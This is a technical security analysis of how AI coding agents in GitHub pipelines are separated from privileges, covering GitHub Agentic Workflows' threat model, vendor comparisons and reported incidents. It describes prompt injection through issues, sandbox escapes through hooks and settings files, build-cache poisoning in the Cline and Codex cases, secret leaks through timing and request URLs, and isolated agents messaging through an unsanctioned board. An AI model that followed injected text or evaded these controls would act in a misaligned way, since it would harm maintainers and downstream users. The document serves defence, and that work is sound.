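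Next, the job checks the request's target repository. Any repository other than the workflow's own must exactly match an entry on an allowlist, which can't contain wildcards. Unless the maintainers have configured otherwise, the job posts a comment on the issue that started the workflow and ignores any issue number the agent supplies. This rule follows Hardy's remedy for the confused deputy, but it doesn't stop a harmful comment on the right issue. According to the history in GitHub's specification, the same rule for adding and removing labels dates from 12 September 2026.

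Reference resolution replaces temporary identifiers with real ones, so an agent that asks for two new issues can make one refer to the other before either has a number. The job rejects a request if it cannot find the item the request refers to, or if a temporary identifier could mean two different items, but it doesn't check whether the connection between the items makes sense.

The job calls the API only after these steps. GitHub's servers then check the token's permissions and may catch a forbidden action that the earlier steps missed. They accept anything the token allows, including a properly formed pull request that contains a back door.

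A comment that promises a fix would be misleading if the pull request then failed. Agents can avoid this by making one request depend on another, so that the job posts the comment only after it has created the pull request.

### From patch to pull request

The text filters apply to titles, descriptions and comments, but not to the code in a patch. The patch has to pass checks on which files it changes, but an instruction to a language model in a code comment can still reach any model that later reviews the pull request.

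In the running example, `allowed-files` restricts the patch to two directories. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* describes a further check, on by default, for protected files. Judging by the specification's examples, these include `pyproject.toml`, which lists a Python project's dependencies. The job runs this check both before and after applying the patch. It also decodes Git's notation for unusual characters in file names before comparing paths. This addresses the problem, raised in the set argument, of a validator and the tool that applies the patch reading the same path differently.

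Creating a pull request requires write access to the repository's contents, because the job has to create a branch. GitHub's specification calls for minimal permissions and a separate compiler-generated job for each kind of action, but elsewhere it describes one job that handles several kinds with a shared token. In that job, a bug in the code for comments could expose a token that can also push code. Maintainers can prevent this by giving each kind of action its own GitHub App, an automation identity with its own permissions.

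The pull request opens as a draft by default, although the agent can request an ordinary one. It also doesn't start the project's automated tests. GitHub's *Triggering CI* attributes this to a general rule in Actions that stops events from triggering each other. A useful side effect for a hand-off is that hostile code in the patch doesn't run before anyone has looked at it. Many maintainers will still want the test results, and they can supply an additional token that starts the tests. The tests should then run in an isolated job, as described earlier.

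Maintainers can also require a named reviewer to approve the requests before the privileged job starts. GitHub enforces this approval outside the workflow, so the agent can't skip it. A preview mode shows what the workflow would write without writing anything.

These protections cover the built-in route. A workflow's author can also enable outputs that merge pull requests, start other workflows or create a session for another coding agent. Each of these outputs enlarges *E*, the set of effects a compromised agent can cause. An author can also give the agent write permissions directly, or write a custom job that acts on the agent's output. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that the protections do not cover these last two cases, so a workflow's security depends on how its author configures it.

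### The threats GitHub names

GitHub's specification introduces its threat model as covering five threats but now lists eight, each with the risk that GitHub believes remains.

| Threat | Main defences | Remaining risk, according to GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| T1: Prompt injection | Count limits, schemas, sanitisation, previews | The agent can produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits |
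| T2: Tampering with the configuration | A hash of the settings, version control | Someone who compromises the source repository can change the workflow at will |
| T3: Leaked credentials | Masking of known secrets, pattern scanning | New formats, disguised credentials and tokens created during the run may escape detection |
| T4: Exhausted resources | Limits on counts, time and file size | The agent can still use a great deal within those limits |
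| T5: Actions on other repositories | Allowlists, token permissions | A badly written allowlist may permit unintended targets |
| T6: Poisoned caches | Separate caches for each level of trust | A compromised machine could alter a cache's stored history |
| T7: Spoofed copies of a repository | Restricted searches, allowlists | An attacker can redirect a permitted action to another directory in the workspace |
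| T8: Private data in public places | Restrictions on public destinations | The author of a workflow outside strict mode can switch the protection off |

The remaining risk under T1 is the most important because it needs no mistake by GitHub or the maintainers. The set argument does not rule it out. In the running example, the agent could post a comment that recommends turning off a security setting as a workaround, or open a pull request that removes the login check, and either would pass all seven steps.

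GitHub suggests monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review for this risk, but these mostly find harm after publication. A maintainer still has to merge the pull request, so there is another check on the bad patch. The comment can't change any code, but it is riskier than the pull request in one respect. Nobody has to approve it unless the maintainers have added an approval step, and the stranger and other users can act on it as soon as it appears.

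For T3, GitHub rates its pattern scanning as only moderately effective, because it misses unfamiliar formats. The length limit doesn't help much either, because a comment can have 65,536 characters, including a footer the system adds. By the earlier calculation, that is room for about 430,000 bits, or more than 3,500 of the 120-bit access keys from that example. GitHub's list of comment settings includes no way to lower the limit to the 1,000 characters assumed in the running example.

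GitHub places side channels and covert channels out of scope. A side channel reveals information by accident, for example through timing, while a covert channel deliberately sends it through something not meant for communication. In a public repository, anyone can see how long a run took. A compromised agent that had read a secret could leak it by finishing quickly for a 0 and slowly for a 1, and neither the detector nor the validation steps would flag it.

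### Where the documents disagree

Version 1.29.8 of the specification contradicts itself about whether the server that records the agent's requests can access GitHub. The component diagram shows this server with permission to write files but "No GitHub API access". But T7, which GitHub added on 23 September 2026, describes a safe-outputs server that holds a GitHub token. This server looks for the right copy of the repository in a workspace where the agent can write, and later commits and pushes from that copy. A section added in the same revision also describes the process doing the search as holding the token.

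The difference matters because the set argument assumes that the agent can act on the outside world only through the artifact. A server that only adds lines to a file gives an attacker little to exploit. But one that holds a token and runs Git on files the attacker has prepared is a privileged consumer inside the agent job, and it acts before the threat-detection job or the seven steps have checked anything.

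The current version of the specification does not settle what the token can do. Pushing requires write access, yet the specification also says that write credentials must stay in the later jobs. Both statements could be true if the server used a read-only token to find the repository and prepare the patch, and the later job ran the same code with a write token to push it, but GitHub doesn't say that it works this way. The specification does require that the agent process itself never hold write credentials, and it acknowledges that a process with a token works on files the agent controls. The diagram is probably out of date. It also shows the server communicating over HTTP, whereas a later section has it use standard input and output, and it gives the agent no network access, despite the allowlist.

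GitHub's documentation also contradicts itself about requests for other repositories. According to the security section, the privileged job must reject them if the maintainers have set no allowlist, but according to the reference entry for the global allowlist, `allowed-github-references`, an empty list imposes no restriction. The FAQ instead describes the setting as controlling whether references such as "#123" become links. Maintainers can avoid the ambiguity by listing the permitted repositories under each type of output and issuing a token that works only for those repositories.

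The documents also disagree about sanitisation. One list in the specification has seven transformations and another has five, and only the longer one removes HTML comments. A programmer who followed the shorter list could leave instructions hidden in those comments and still believe the code met the specification.

GitHub writes some of the requirements in set notation, but they specify what the software must do and don't prove that it does it. For example, one requires that the agent's permissions never overlap with the set of write permissions during the run. GitHub checks this by scanning workflow files for declared permissions and inspecting the token available to the agent. These checks can find a job with the wrong permissions, but they would not detect another process using its own token on the agent's behalf, which is the danger in T7. The specification names some automated checks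 and unit tests, but lists a formal conformance test suite as future work. It also rates how well each defence works, often as "High", but gives no measurements.

For a particular workflow, the lock file is better evidence than the diagrams because it contains the permissions and steps that GitHub Actions will use. A maintainer can read it to check whether the recording server receives a token and what that token allows.

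## Hand-offs in other deployed coding agents

Other vendors also limit what their coding agents can change, but they put the boundary in different places. OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent (formerly the Copilot coding agent) can each work in the cloud on a copy of a repository. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish GitHub Actions, packaged steps that run their agents inside a project's own automated jobs. The table compares these five tools under their default settings or, for Codex's action, the settings in OpenAI's sample workflow. Its entries come from the vendors' documentation, so they describe intended behaviour.

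| Product | Credentials within the agent's reach | Internet access | What it hands over | Who approves it | What runs before approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex in the cloud | Environment variables set by the user, but not the configured secrets | Off | A diff | The user, before opening a pull request | Checks in the agent's container |
| Claude Code on the web | A short-lived session credential and the user's environment variables | Package registries and other listed domains | A pushed branch | Nobody before the push | Tests in the agent's virtual machine, then any project jobs that the push starts |
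| Copilot cloud agent | Permission for simple pushes to one branch | Restricted by a firewall | A draft pull request | A person, before merging | Security scans, while the project's workflows wait for a click |
| Codex GitHub Action | A job token that can read code and write to pull requests; a proxy handles the OpenAI key | Off for the agent's commands | A message that a second job posts | Nobody before posting | Whatever else the workflow's author adds |
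| Claude Code GitHub Action | A Claude credential and GitHub access to write code, issues and pull requests | Whatever the job's machine allows | Pushed commits and comments | Nobody before the push | Any project jobs that the push starts |

### Whose text reaches the agent

By default, only people with write access to the repository can start Copilot or either of the two GitHub Actions. GitHub also hides comments from Copilot if their author lacks write access. A stranger therefore can't start an agent on their own bug report, but a maintainer who assigns the report to an agent gives it the stranger's text. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* warns about this case with an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a GitHub issue, and instructions in the issue make the agent send a commit message to an attacker's server.

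Copilot's input filter removes HTML comments and other hidden text before the agent reads an issue. Like the similar step in GitHub Agentic Workflows, it does not remove injections written in visible text.

Maintainers can also let outsiders start the agent in Anthropic's action through the `allowed_non_write_users` setting, for example to sort new issues automatically. According to the release note *github anthropics/claude-code-action v1.0.77*, this setting now makes Claude Code strip Anthropic's and cloud providers' credentials from the environment of every command it starts. The main Claude process keeps them because it has to call the model. Removing the credentials makes it harder to steal the model key through an injected command, but the agent can still write to the repository.

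### An agent that returns a diff

Suppose a maintainer asks Codex in the cloud to fix the stranger's bug. According to OpenAI's *Cloud environments*, Codex creates a container, checks out the chosen branch and runs a setup script that can use the internet to install dependencies. It then deletes the configured secrets and, unless the user has chosen otherwise, cuts off the internet. The model starts editing files and running checks only after these steps. When it finishes, the maintainer sees an answer and a diff, and can open a pull request or ask for changes.

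If an attacker takes over the agent through the bug report, they can run any command in the container, write any diff and add a misleading explanation. But the repository doesn't change until the maintainer opens the pull request. In the set argument, *E* contains only what the agent can show the maintainer. The attacker could hide an access key in the diff, because environment variables stay available for the whole task, but they would see the key only if the maintainer published the diff.

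The order of the phases protects secrets from the model but not from the packages the setup script installs. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* confirms that setup has both the secrets and network access, so a malicious dependency could read a secret and send it away before the model starts. A setup script might also save a secret, such as the login for a private package registry, to a file, and deleting the original variable wouldn't delete that copy. Codex can reuse the container's state for up to 12 hours, and on business plans OpenAI shares this cache among all users of an environment. A harmful package from one setup could therefore end up in a colleague's task.

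OpenAI describes the two phases without explaining what happens to the GitHub token that Codex uses to copy the repository. OpenAI limited access to GitHub tokens in January 2026, after the disclosure described in BeyondTrust's *How Command Injection Vulnerability in OpenAI Codex Leads to GitHub Token Compromise*.

Giving the agent internet access removes much of the protection for confidentiality. OpenAI lets users restrict that access to listed domains and to GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally fetch information rather than submit it. This blocks ordinary uploads, but the agent can still send a secret in the URL of a GET request.

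### An agent that pushes through a proxy

Claude Code on the web gives the agent a fresh virtual machine and lets it push to GitHub itself. Anthropic keeps the user's GitHub token on its own servers and gives the machine a credential that is valid only for that session. When the agent pushes, its Git client sends this credential and the changes to a proxy. The proxy checks them, replaces the session credential with the user's GitHub token and forwards the push. A compromised agent can use the user's access during the session but can't steal the token to use later. The attacker in the 0DIN demonstration could steal credentials from a developer's computer and use them later.

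In the original design, described in Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the proxy also checked that the agent pushed only to the configured branch. With this check, an attacker who took over the agent could still push any code to that branch, repeatedly, before the maintainer had seen any of it, but could not push to the main or release branches.

Even a push to one harmless-looking branch poses two risks that a diff doesn't. If the repository is public, the attacker can read the branch immediately, so the agent can leak a secret from the virtual machine by committing it. The push can also start automated jobs that run the attacker's code.

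Anthropic has since changed the rule. According to an earlier copy of its documentation, *Configure cloud environments*, a session could push only to its current working branch. According to the current version, the proxy rejects attempts to delete a branch or to push anything other than a branch, such as a tag, but "doesn't limit which branches a push can update". Neither version explains the change. Anthropic now tells maintainers to restrict branches with GitHub's protection rules. Those rules apply to the access that the user connected, and Anthropic warns that a rule the user can bypass doesn't block the session either.

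In the running example, a maintainer who can bypass the rules might connect their account and ask Claude Code to fix the bug the stranger reported. If the report took over the agent, the attacker could push straight to the main branch. This is Hardy's confused deputy again, because the agent chooses the branch while the proxy supplies the maintainer's authority. The maintainer can prevent this by connecting an account that can't bypass the rules and protecting every branch that matters.

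GitHub says Copilot can push only to a new branch whose name begins with `copilot/`, or to an existing pull request's branch if someone mentions `@copilot` on that pull request. It also can't run `git push` or other Git commands directly.

### Comments and other secrets

The proxy in Claude Code on the web also handles requests to read issues and post comments, limited to the repositories attached to the session. With auto-fix enabled, Claude watches a pull request, pushes repairs when a test fails or a reviewer objects, and may reply to reviewers. The replies appear under the user's name, labeled as written by Claude Code. Anthropic warns that some projects use tools such as Atlantis, which can change live infrastructure in response to a comment. In such a project, Claude's comment is an artifact that could trigger those changes, and a label meant for human readers may not prevent them.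 Anthropic recommends reviewing this automation before enabling auto-fix, and considering leaving auto-fix off.

The two cloud products also treat other secrets differently. Codex deletes configured secrets before the model starts, so the agent can neither read nor use them. Claude Code can instead store a key as a "network secret". When the agent sends a request to a listed host, a proxy attaches the key after the request leaves the virtual machine. This lets the agent test code that calls an outside service. A compromised agent can't read the key, but it can make any request the key permits, which may include deleting records. Maintainers can limit the damage by storing a key that can only be used to read test data.

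Anthropic advises against putting secrets in ordinary environment variables, because the agent's commands can read them. The default network settings wouldn't reliably stop those commands from sending a secret out. They allow connections to package registries, but also to large parts of Amazon's and Google's cloud services, where an attacker can rent storage and receive an upload. Even with network access disabled, the machine can reach Anthropic's own service, and Anthropic acknowledges that data may leave that way.

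### Agents inside the project's own jobs

When a coding agent runs as a GitHub Action, whoever writes the workflow decides most of how privileges are separated. The sample workflow in OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* reviews pull requests with a small hand-off between two jobs. The first job runs Codex on the code and outputs its final message. The second job, which runs no model, posts that message as a comment.

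The second job takes the pull request's number from GitHub's record of the event, so a compromised agent can't send the comment somewhere else. The message arrives in an environment variable, which GitHub Agentic Workflows forbids for requests. The script uses the variable only as the comment's text, so nothing in it runs as code. But the script doesn't filter the text, so the comment can contain a phishing link or a false assurance that the patch is safe.

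The sample also gives the first job, which runs the agent, permission to write to pull requests. That job doesn't appear to need the permission, because the second job does the posting. If a compromised agent obtained the first job's token and could reach GitHub, it could bypass the second job.

The action protects the OpenAI key by passing requests through a proxy and, by default, removing the agent's ability to run commands as the machine's administrator. An administrator could read the key from the proxy's memory, so OpenAI warns against relying on the action's `read-only` setting alone. That setting stops Codex from changing files or using the network but leaves it running with elevated privileges. OpenAI's automation guidance also advises against giving the key to a whole job that runs code from the repository, since that code could include a hostile build script or test.

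OpenAI also recommends making Codex the last step in a job so that later steps don't inherit anything it changed. For example, a compromised agent could replace a program that a later step runs with more privileges. If more work must follow, the action's project page suggests sending the output to a new job on a new machine. That machine starts clean and receives only the artifact, as in the hand-off described at the start.

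Anthropic's action comes closer to giving the agent direct access. It relies on a GitHub App with permission to read and write code, issues and pull requests, and Claude pushes its own commits. But when a workflow runs a plain-text prompt automatically, for instance on a schedule, Claude has no shell and no access to GitHub's API until whoever wrote the workflow grants the necessary tools. For a daily report, they can grant two tools that read commits and issues, and none that write. An agent that fixes bugs needs to edit and push code, though, so the main safeguards are branch rules and the maintainer's review before merging.

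### When the project's own jobs run the patch

A project's tests often run on a patch before anyone reads it. On public repositories, as Anthropic notes, GitHub withholds secrets from workflows that a pull request from a fork (someone else's copy of the repository) triggers, so the tests would run a stranger's hostile patch without those secrets. But if the stranger uses a bug report to make an agent write the same patch, the agent pushes it to a branch inside the repository, where that protection doesn't apply. The tests may then run the stranger's code with the project's secrets.

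Copilot's default setting closes this gap as long as the maintainer is careful. GitHub Actions workflows don't run on Copilot's pull requests until someone with write access clicks "Approve and run workflows", although a project can turn this requirement off. With Codex in the cloud, the user can read the diff before deciding whether to open the pull request that would start the tests.

Claude Code on the web has no such pause, and its auto-fix feature depends on test results arriving without one. With the GitHub Action, as in GitHub Agentic Workflows, commits made with a workflow's built-in token don't start the project's tests. Anthropic tells affected users to authenticate as the Claude GitHub App instead, which lets the tests start without a pause. A project that follows this advice should first move its tests to a job without secrets.

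Before Copilot finishes a pull request, it scans its code with CodeQL, looks for exposed secrets, checks new dependencies against a database of known malware and vulnerabilities, and gets a review from Copilot's code reviewer. GitHub presents these scans as a way to improve the code of an honest agent, and doesn't say whether a compromised agent could skip them. They would also miss many deliberate flaws, as CodeQL did in the experiment by Chen and colleagues.

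Copilot's approval rules are stricter. Copilot can't mark its own pull request as ready for review, approve it or merge it, and the person who requested the work can't approve it either. In a project that requires one approval, a second person therefore has to give it. Saltzer and Schroeder called this two-key rule separation of privilege. GitHub also signs Copilot's commits, which shows that nobody has altered them since Copilot made them but gives no assurance about the code itself.

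### How common exposed workflows are

Microsoft (2026) finds the same risky pattern in different vendors' agents for automated pipelines. The agents read text from outsiders while they have access to secrets, repository data and tools such as a shell. Microsoft examined how these integrations work and did not count the repositories that use them.

A scan of public workflow files could easily get that count wrong. Counting every workflow that runs an agent with write permission would include many that only trusted people can start. It would also miss some exposed ones, because Claude Code's action normally gets write access from the GitHub App, not from the permissions in the workflow file. A scan could look for settings that let outsiders start an agent, such as `allowed_non_write_users`, but workflow files contain no record of how often maintainers ask an agent to work on a stranger's bug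 report.

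## Reported vulnerabilities: artifacts that trusted tools execute or reuse

A coding agent on a developer's computer often runs in a sandbox, which lets it edit the project folder but keeps it away from the rest of the machine. The developer's editor and Git client run outside the sandbox and read the same folder. In July 2026, the security company Pillar reported seven ways for an agent to escape the sandbox. In most of them, the agent stayed within its permissions and wrote a file that one of the developer's programs later ran.

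### What the agent runs, what it writes and what the host trusts

Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, describe the boundary as three layers: the programs the agent can run, the files it can write, and what programs outside the sandbox later do with those files. A sandbox controls the agent's commands and writes, but not the editor, which runs outside it. The researchers therefore include in the agent's blast radius everything it can write that the host later trusts.

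Python projects often keep their own interpreter (the program that runs Python code) inside the project folder. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has a Python extension that looks for this interpreter and runs it during the search. The agent had access to the project folder and could change the interpreter, which the extension then ran outside the sandbox.

Project settings can have the same effect. A hook is a command that a tool runs at a certain moment, such as the start of a session. A settings file containing a hook looks like data and would pass a validator that checks only its format, but whoever writes the file chooses a command for the host to run. Developers have used such files for years to build and test projects. Cohen and colleagues argue that agents break the assumption that a person wrote these files and a colleague reviewed them.

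| Product | What trusted the agent's output | What that component could do | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | The Python extension, which ran an interpreter the agent could change | Run code outside the sandbox | Fixed |
| Cursor | The Git extension, because the sandbox protected Git's settings by folder name and Git can keep them under another name | Run code outside the sandbox | Patched in version 3.0.0 |
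| Cursor | The hook engine, which took commands from the project folder | Run code outside the sandbox | Patched in version 3.0.0 |
| Antigravity | The task runner, which took tasks from the project folder | Run code outside the sandbox | Severity downgraded |
| Antigravity | A macOS sandbox profile that allowed whatever it did not forbid | Decide which system features the agent could reach | Severity downgraded |
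| Codex CLI | A list of safe commands that checked a Git command's name but not its arguments | Let a command skip approval | Patched in version 0.95.0, with a bounty for a high-severity bug |
| Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI | Docker's background service, which accepted requests from the agent | Do work on the host that the agent could not | Listed as fixed, under a single advisory |

Cohen and colleagues recommend that vendors start with a sandbox that denies everything and allow only what the agent needs. A code editor should ask the developer before it runs automation that an agent has created or changed, and should put its helper programs under the same restrictions as the agent. Lists of safe commands should cover the whole command, including its arguments and side effects.

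### The disagreement over severity

Google, which makes both Gemini CLI and Antigravity, accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but lowered their severity because an attacker would need to trick the developer or get them to trust a repository that contains an injection. According to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents' sandboxes without ever breaking them*, Google did not patch either problem. Pillar objects that developers who use these agents run this risk every day.

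Google's argument concerns how likely an attacker is to take over the agent. But a sandbox exists for when an attacker has already done so, so the difficulty of a takeover is a weak reason to leave a gap in the sandbox, though a better reason to fix other bugs first. Pillar sells a product that monitors these hand-offs between agents and host programs, and it gives no figures for how often an attack would succeed, so its reports don't establish how urgent the repairs are.

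### Settings files that did not exist yet

Kalendarov, Zamir and Beber of Cymulate, a company that sells attack simulations, found the same kind of mistake in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In *The Race to Ship AI Tools Left Security Behind*, they call it a configuration-based sandbox escape. Most of their demonstrations start with hostile code already running in the sandbox, which is also the starting assumption of privilege separation, so they test only whether the sandbox contains that code.

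On Linux, Claude Code's sandbox made the project's settings file read-only, but only if the file existed when the session began, and most projects don't have one. The folder that would hold it was writable, so a compromised agent could create the file and put a hook in it. The next time the developer started Claude Code outside the sandbox in that project, it loaded the file and ran the hook with the developer's full rights. Kalendarov and colleagues, who reported this on 5 January 2026, recommend protecting the path whether or not the file exists. Anthropic fixed the vulnerability in version 2.1.2 on 21 January.

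Codex CLI had a similar gap. If a project had no Codex configuration folder, the file-editing tool could create one without asking the user. Settings in that folder can name a command for desktop notifications, and Codex ran that command outside the sandbox. OpenAI closed the report as "informational", saying that prompt injection was out of scope and that changes to this configuration need the user's approval. Kalendarov and colleagues replied that injection was only the delivery method and that their demonstration had produced no approval request. OpenAI did not reply again.

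OpenAI had responded differently to a similar report six months earlier. In August 2025, Check Point Research told OpenAI that Codex CLI trusted files supplied by a project. Thirteen days later, OpenAI released a fix that stopped a project file from silently moving Codex's configuration into the project folder.

Gemini CLI's sandbox gave the agent write access to the user's main settings folder, so one compromised session could change how the program started in every other folder. On Windows, Gemini CLI also searched the project folder for its container software before searching the system's own folders, so a program planted in the project could run before the sandbox existed. Keeping the settings folder out of the container and starting the container software from a fixed location would fix these problems. Google acknowledged the report in January but had neither released a patch nor announced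 a decision when Cymulate published its findings on 7 April 2026. Cymulate advises users to run the agent in a container they control, with no access to sensitive folders on the host.

### Choosing which files an agent may write

The set argument requires the consumer to do *e* and nothing more. On a developer's computer, every program that reads the project folder is a consumer. Let *P* be the set of paths the agent can write, and let *X*ᵢ be the set of paths from which host program *i* takes code or commands. With *n* such programs, the agent cannot make any of them run its code through these files if

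*P* ∩ (*X*₁ ∪ *X*₂ ∪ … ∪ *X*ₙ) = ∅.

A denylist allows the whole project folder except the dangerous paths that its designers know about. It fails if they forget one, if the developer installs an extension that reads settings from somewhere new, or if a program can take its settings from an unexpected path, as Git did in Cursor. An allowlist permits only the paths that the task needs. In the running example, the validator accepts changes only in `src` and `tests`, so it rejects a patch that adds editor tasks or hooks at the top level, even if the maintainers don't know about the feature that would run them.

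But an agent that fixes bugs has to write source code, and the test runner has to execute it, so no choice of paths can make the intersection empty. The test runner therefore still has to run in isolation, as described earlier.

A disposable workspace also helps. When the agent works in a container that the pipeline deletes afterwards, the developer's editor never opens the folder, and any hooks or altered interpreters are deleted with the container. The pipeline keeps only the patch, but it still needs the list of allowed paths, because if a maintainer later opens the patched branch on their own computer, their editor will read it like any other project.

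### When one stage trusts another stage's files

A later stage of the same agent can also consume an artifact. The security company Novee found that files from one Codex stage became trusted context for the next. NVIDIA demonstrated a similar flaw, in which Codex followed instructions in an AGENTS.md file that a hostile library had planted. NVIDIA recommends pinning dependencies to exact versions and monitoring instruction files for unexpected changes. A pipeline could go further and load instruction files only from a commit that the maintainers have reviewed, ignoring any that an earlier stage left in the workspace.

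Agents in separate containers can still communicate if they find a shared place to write. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board.

### The unauthorised Cline release

In projects on GitHub, the shared place is often the build cache, which stores downloaded packages so that later jobs don't have to fetch them again. Jobs with very different privileges may use the same cache, as they did in the project for Cline, an open-source coding assistant. In February 2026, someone published an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program.

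In December 2025, Cline's maintainers added an agent to sort new GitHub issues. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan, explains that anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening an issue, and that it could run shell commands. Its GitHub token was restricted and the only secret directly exposed to it was the key for Anthropic's model, so its credentials alone gave it little power to do harm.

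But the agent's job could also write to the main branch's build cache. A nightly publishing job restored packages from that cache while it had the tokens for releasing Cline. An attacker who took over the agent could put hostile code in the cache and wait for the publishing job to run it. The nightly tokens could also publish ordinary releases, because two of the marketplaces tie a token to the publisher, and Cline used one package on npm, the JavaScript package registry, for both kinds of release.

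Khan reported the problem on 1 January 2026, got no substantive reply, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day, stopped using the cache in its publishing jobs and replaced its credentials, but it deleted the wrong npm token. On 17 February, someone used the token that was still valid to publish version 2.3.0, which also installed the agent platform OpenClaw on users' machines. According to The Hacker News' *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026), the release was available for about eight hours and had roughly 4,000 downloads. The attacker could have used the same token to publish malware, but a researcher at Endor Labs judged the impact of this release low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the installation didn't start its background service.

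Cline confirmed the misuse of the token, but nobody has established how the attacker got it. Khan found signs that someone had poisoned the cache in several nightly runs between 31 January and 3 February. He calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but says he can't be sure. He had reproduced the prompt injection in his own copy of the repository, where it worked in every test.

Khan recommends removing the shell and file-writing tools from such an agent, and not using caches in any job that holds publishing secrets. He also advises publishing nightly versions under a separate name, with credentials that give no access to the main product. Cline changed its npm publishing to support short-lived identity tokens from GitHub Actions. If a project also disables its old stored tokens, an attacker cannot steal a long-lived token and use it weeks later.

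### From an issue label towards a Codex release

Short-lived tokens don't help if hostile code gets into the publishing process. In November 2026, Depi, a company that looks for weaknesses in software supply chains, described such a path in *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026). Worty and Madder started from an agent that suggested labels for new issues in OpenAI's public Codex repository. They say they gained control of the pipeline that publishes the official Codex package on npm, which has millions of downloads a month.

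Antipov (2026), in *Песочница Codex не удержала ИИ-агента*, gives a fuller and more cautious account. Any GitHub user could start the labelling agent, and the user's text went straight into the agent's prompt. The agent ran in a sandbox and had no GitHub tokens in its environment. But the process that controlled the job held tokens in its memory, and the sandbox left open a debugging channel to that process. An attacker could use those tokens to put a hostile file in the build cache for a more privileged job to restore and run. The rest of the path led to the job that publishes Codex.

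The researchers ran commands and extracted tokens only in their own test environment, and they did not publish a malicious version. They tested the sandbox escape with a setting that let Codex write to its workspace, whereas OpenAI's public workflow used a read-only setting. GitHub had restricted cache writing in June, which may have blocked another step of the attack. The report therefore demonstrates several steps of the attack but not the complete sequence.

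The path ended at trusted publishing, in which npm accepts a short-lived identity from a project's release process instead of a stored token. Cline adopted this kind of arrangement after its own incident. It protects against a stolen password, but npm still accepts a bad package if an attacker controls the process that publishes it.

OpenAI replaced the labelling agent with a single call to a model that has no tools for running commands. It paid an initial bounty of $1,000, and its final assessment was still pending when Antipov wrote. The new design is a small hand-off: the model returns text, and an ordinary program decides what to do with it. If the program accepts only labels from a fixed list, the worst an attacker can do is choose the wrong ones. But in the running example, a label starts the agent that fixes bugs. If the labelling program could add that label with a token whose actions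 start other workflows, a stranger could start the agent without a maintainer's decision.

### Repairs to the build cache

Before June 2026, every GitHub Actions workflow could write to the cache, including those that outsiders could start. GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026) explains that workflows now get read-only access to the main branch's cache if they are started by a type of event that someone without write access to the repository can trigger. An agent that runs whenever anyone opens an issue appears to fall under this rule, so the route Khan found in Cline's repository should no longer work in the same form. In September, GitHub added a `cache-mode` setting, which *GitHub Actions Adds cache-mode to Limit Cache Poisoning Risk* (Gooding, 2026) describes as a least-privilege control for the cache.

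Agents may also need memory that lasts between runs, which GitHub Agentic Workflows keeps in the same cache service. GitHub's specification lists contamination of this memory as threat T6. For example, an agent that reads strangers' issues could save false analysis results, and a more trusted agent could later treat them as fact. The specification calls this a violation of Bell-LaPadula, the military secrecy model, but the rule it states is Biba's, because it forbids less trusted runs from writing what more trusted runs read.

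GitHub's answer is to give each run one of four integrity levels. From most to least trusted, they are `merged`, `approved`, `unapproved` and `none`. A run's level comes from the filter that decides which content its agent may read, so an agent that accepts anyone's text has the level `none`. The level is part of the cache key, the name under which the system saves and finds the memory:

```text
memory-{integrity level}-{policy hash}-{workflow}-{run}
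```

The policy hash is a short digest of the filter's settings. If the maintainers change those settings, the key changes, so new runs don't inherit memory saved under the old rules.

Inside the cache, each level also has its own Git branch. Before an agent starts, the system merges the branches of all more trusted levels into the branch for the agent's level. An `unapproved` run therefore sees what `merged` and `approved` runs saved, and the system keeps their version if two files conflict. After the run, the system saves the agent's changes only on the branch for its own level, so more trusted runs don't see them.

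These rules don't protect runs at the same level from each other. If the maintainers in the running example turned on this memory, every run would have the level `none`, because the agent has to read strangers' reports. A hostile report in March could leave a false note in the memory that affects a repair in April. The maintainers can avoid this by leaving the memory off, as the configuration shown earlier does.

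The specification also makes two exceptions for older caches that weaken the separation. First, if the system finds no cache at the right level, it may fall back to any key that begins with `memory-`, which could belong to another level. The separate branches should still keep the contents apart, but GitHub acknowledges that a compromised machine could alter the branches. GitHub plans to remove the fallback key in a future major version. Second, the system imports files saved before the levels existed onto the `merged` branch, although the specification says their origin is unknowable. Under Biba's rule, files of unknown origin belong at the lowest level.

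### A list of checkouts that the agent cannot edit

A trusted program can also go wrong by relying on the agent to identify a folder. Some Agentic Workflows jobs use several repositories, so the program that prepares a pull request has to find the right copy in the workspace. Git stores a repository's address in a settings file inside the copy. In threat T7, a compromised agent creates a folder with settings that falsely identify it as a copy of a permitted repository, and the program, which holds a GitHub token, works in that folder.

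GitHub's main repair is to have the compiler write a list of checkouts before the agent starts. The program consults this list first and searches the workspace only if the list has no usable entry for the repository. During a search, it must stay inside the workspace, ignore copies whose stated origin is another host, and avoid any Git command that could run a program chosen by the agent. It must also check the target against the maintainers' list of permitted repositories before it uses the result.

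A false address can still direct the program to the wrong folder during a search. GitHub points out that the agent already controls the content of a pull request, so this gives an attacker little new power over the patch. The larger danger is that the agent's settings might run code in a process with a token, and the restrictions on Git commands address that. Maintainers can avoid most searches by declaring every repository in the workflow's settings, which adds each one to the compiler's list.

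### Building a stranger's patch

Attackers exploited the same kind of misplaced trust in build jobs before anyone added agents to them. The `pull_request_target` trigger in GitHub Actions runs a workflow with the project's own token, secrets and cache when someone proposes a change. This is safe for tasks such as adding a label, but if the workflow also fetches and builds the proposed code, a stranger's code runs with those privileges. GitHub (2026) says this mistake has caused several supply-chain incidents. Version 7 of GitHub's standard checkout step, released in June, blocks the common forms of it.

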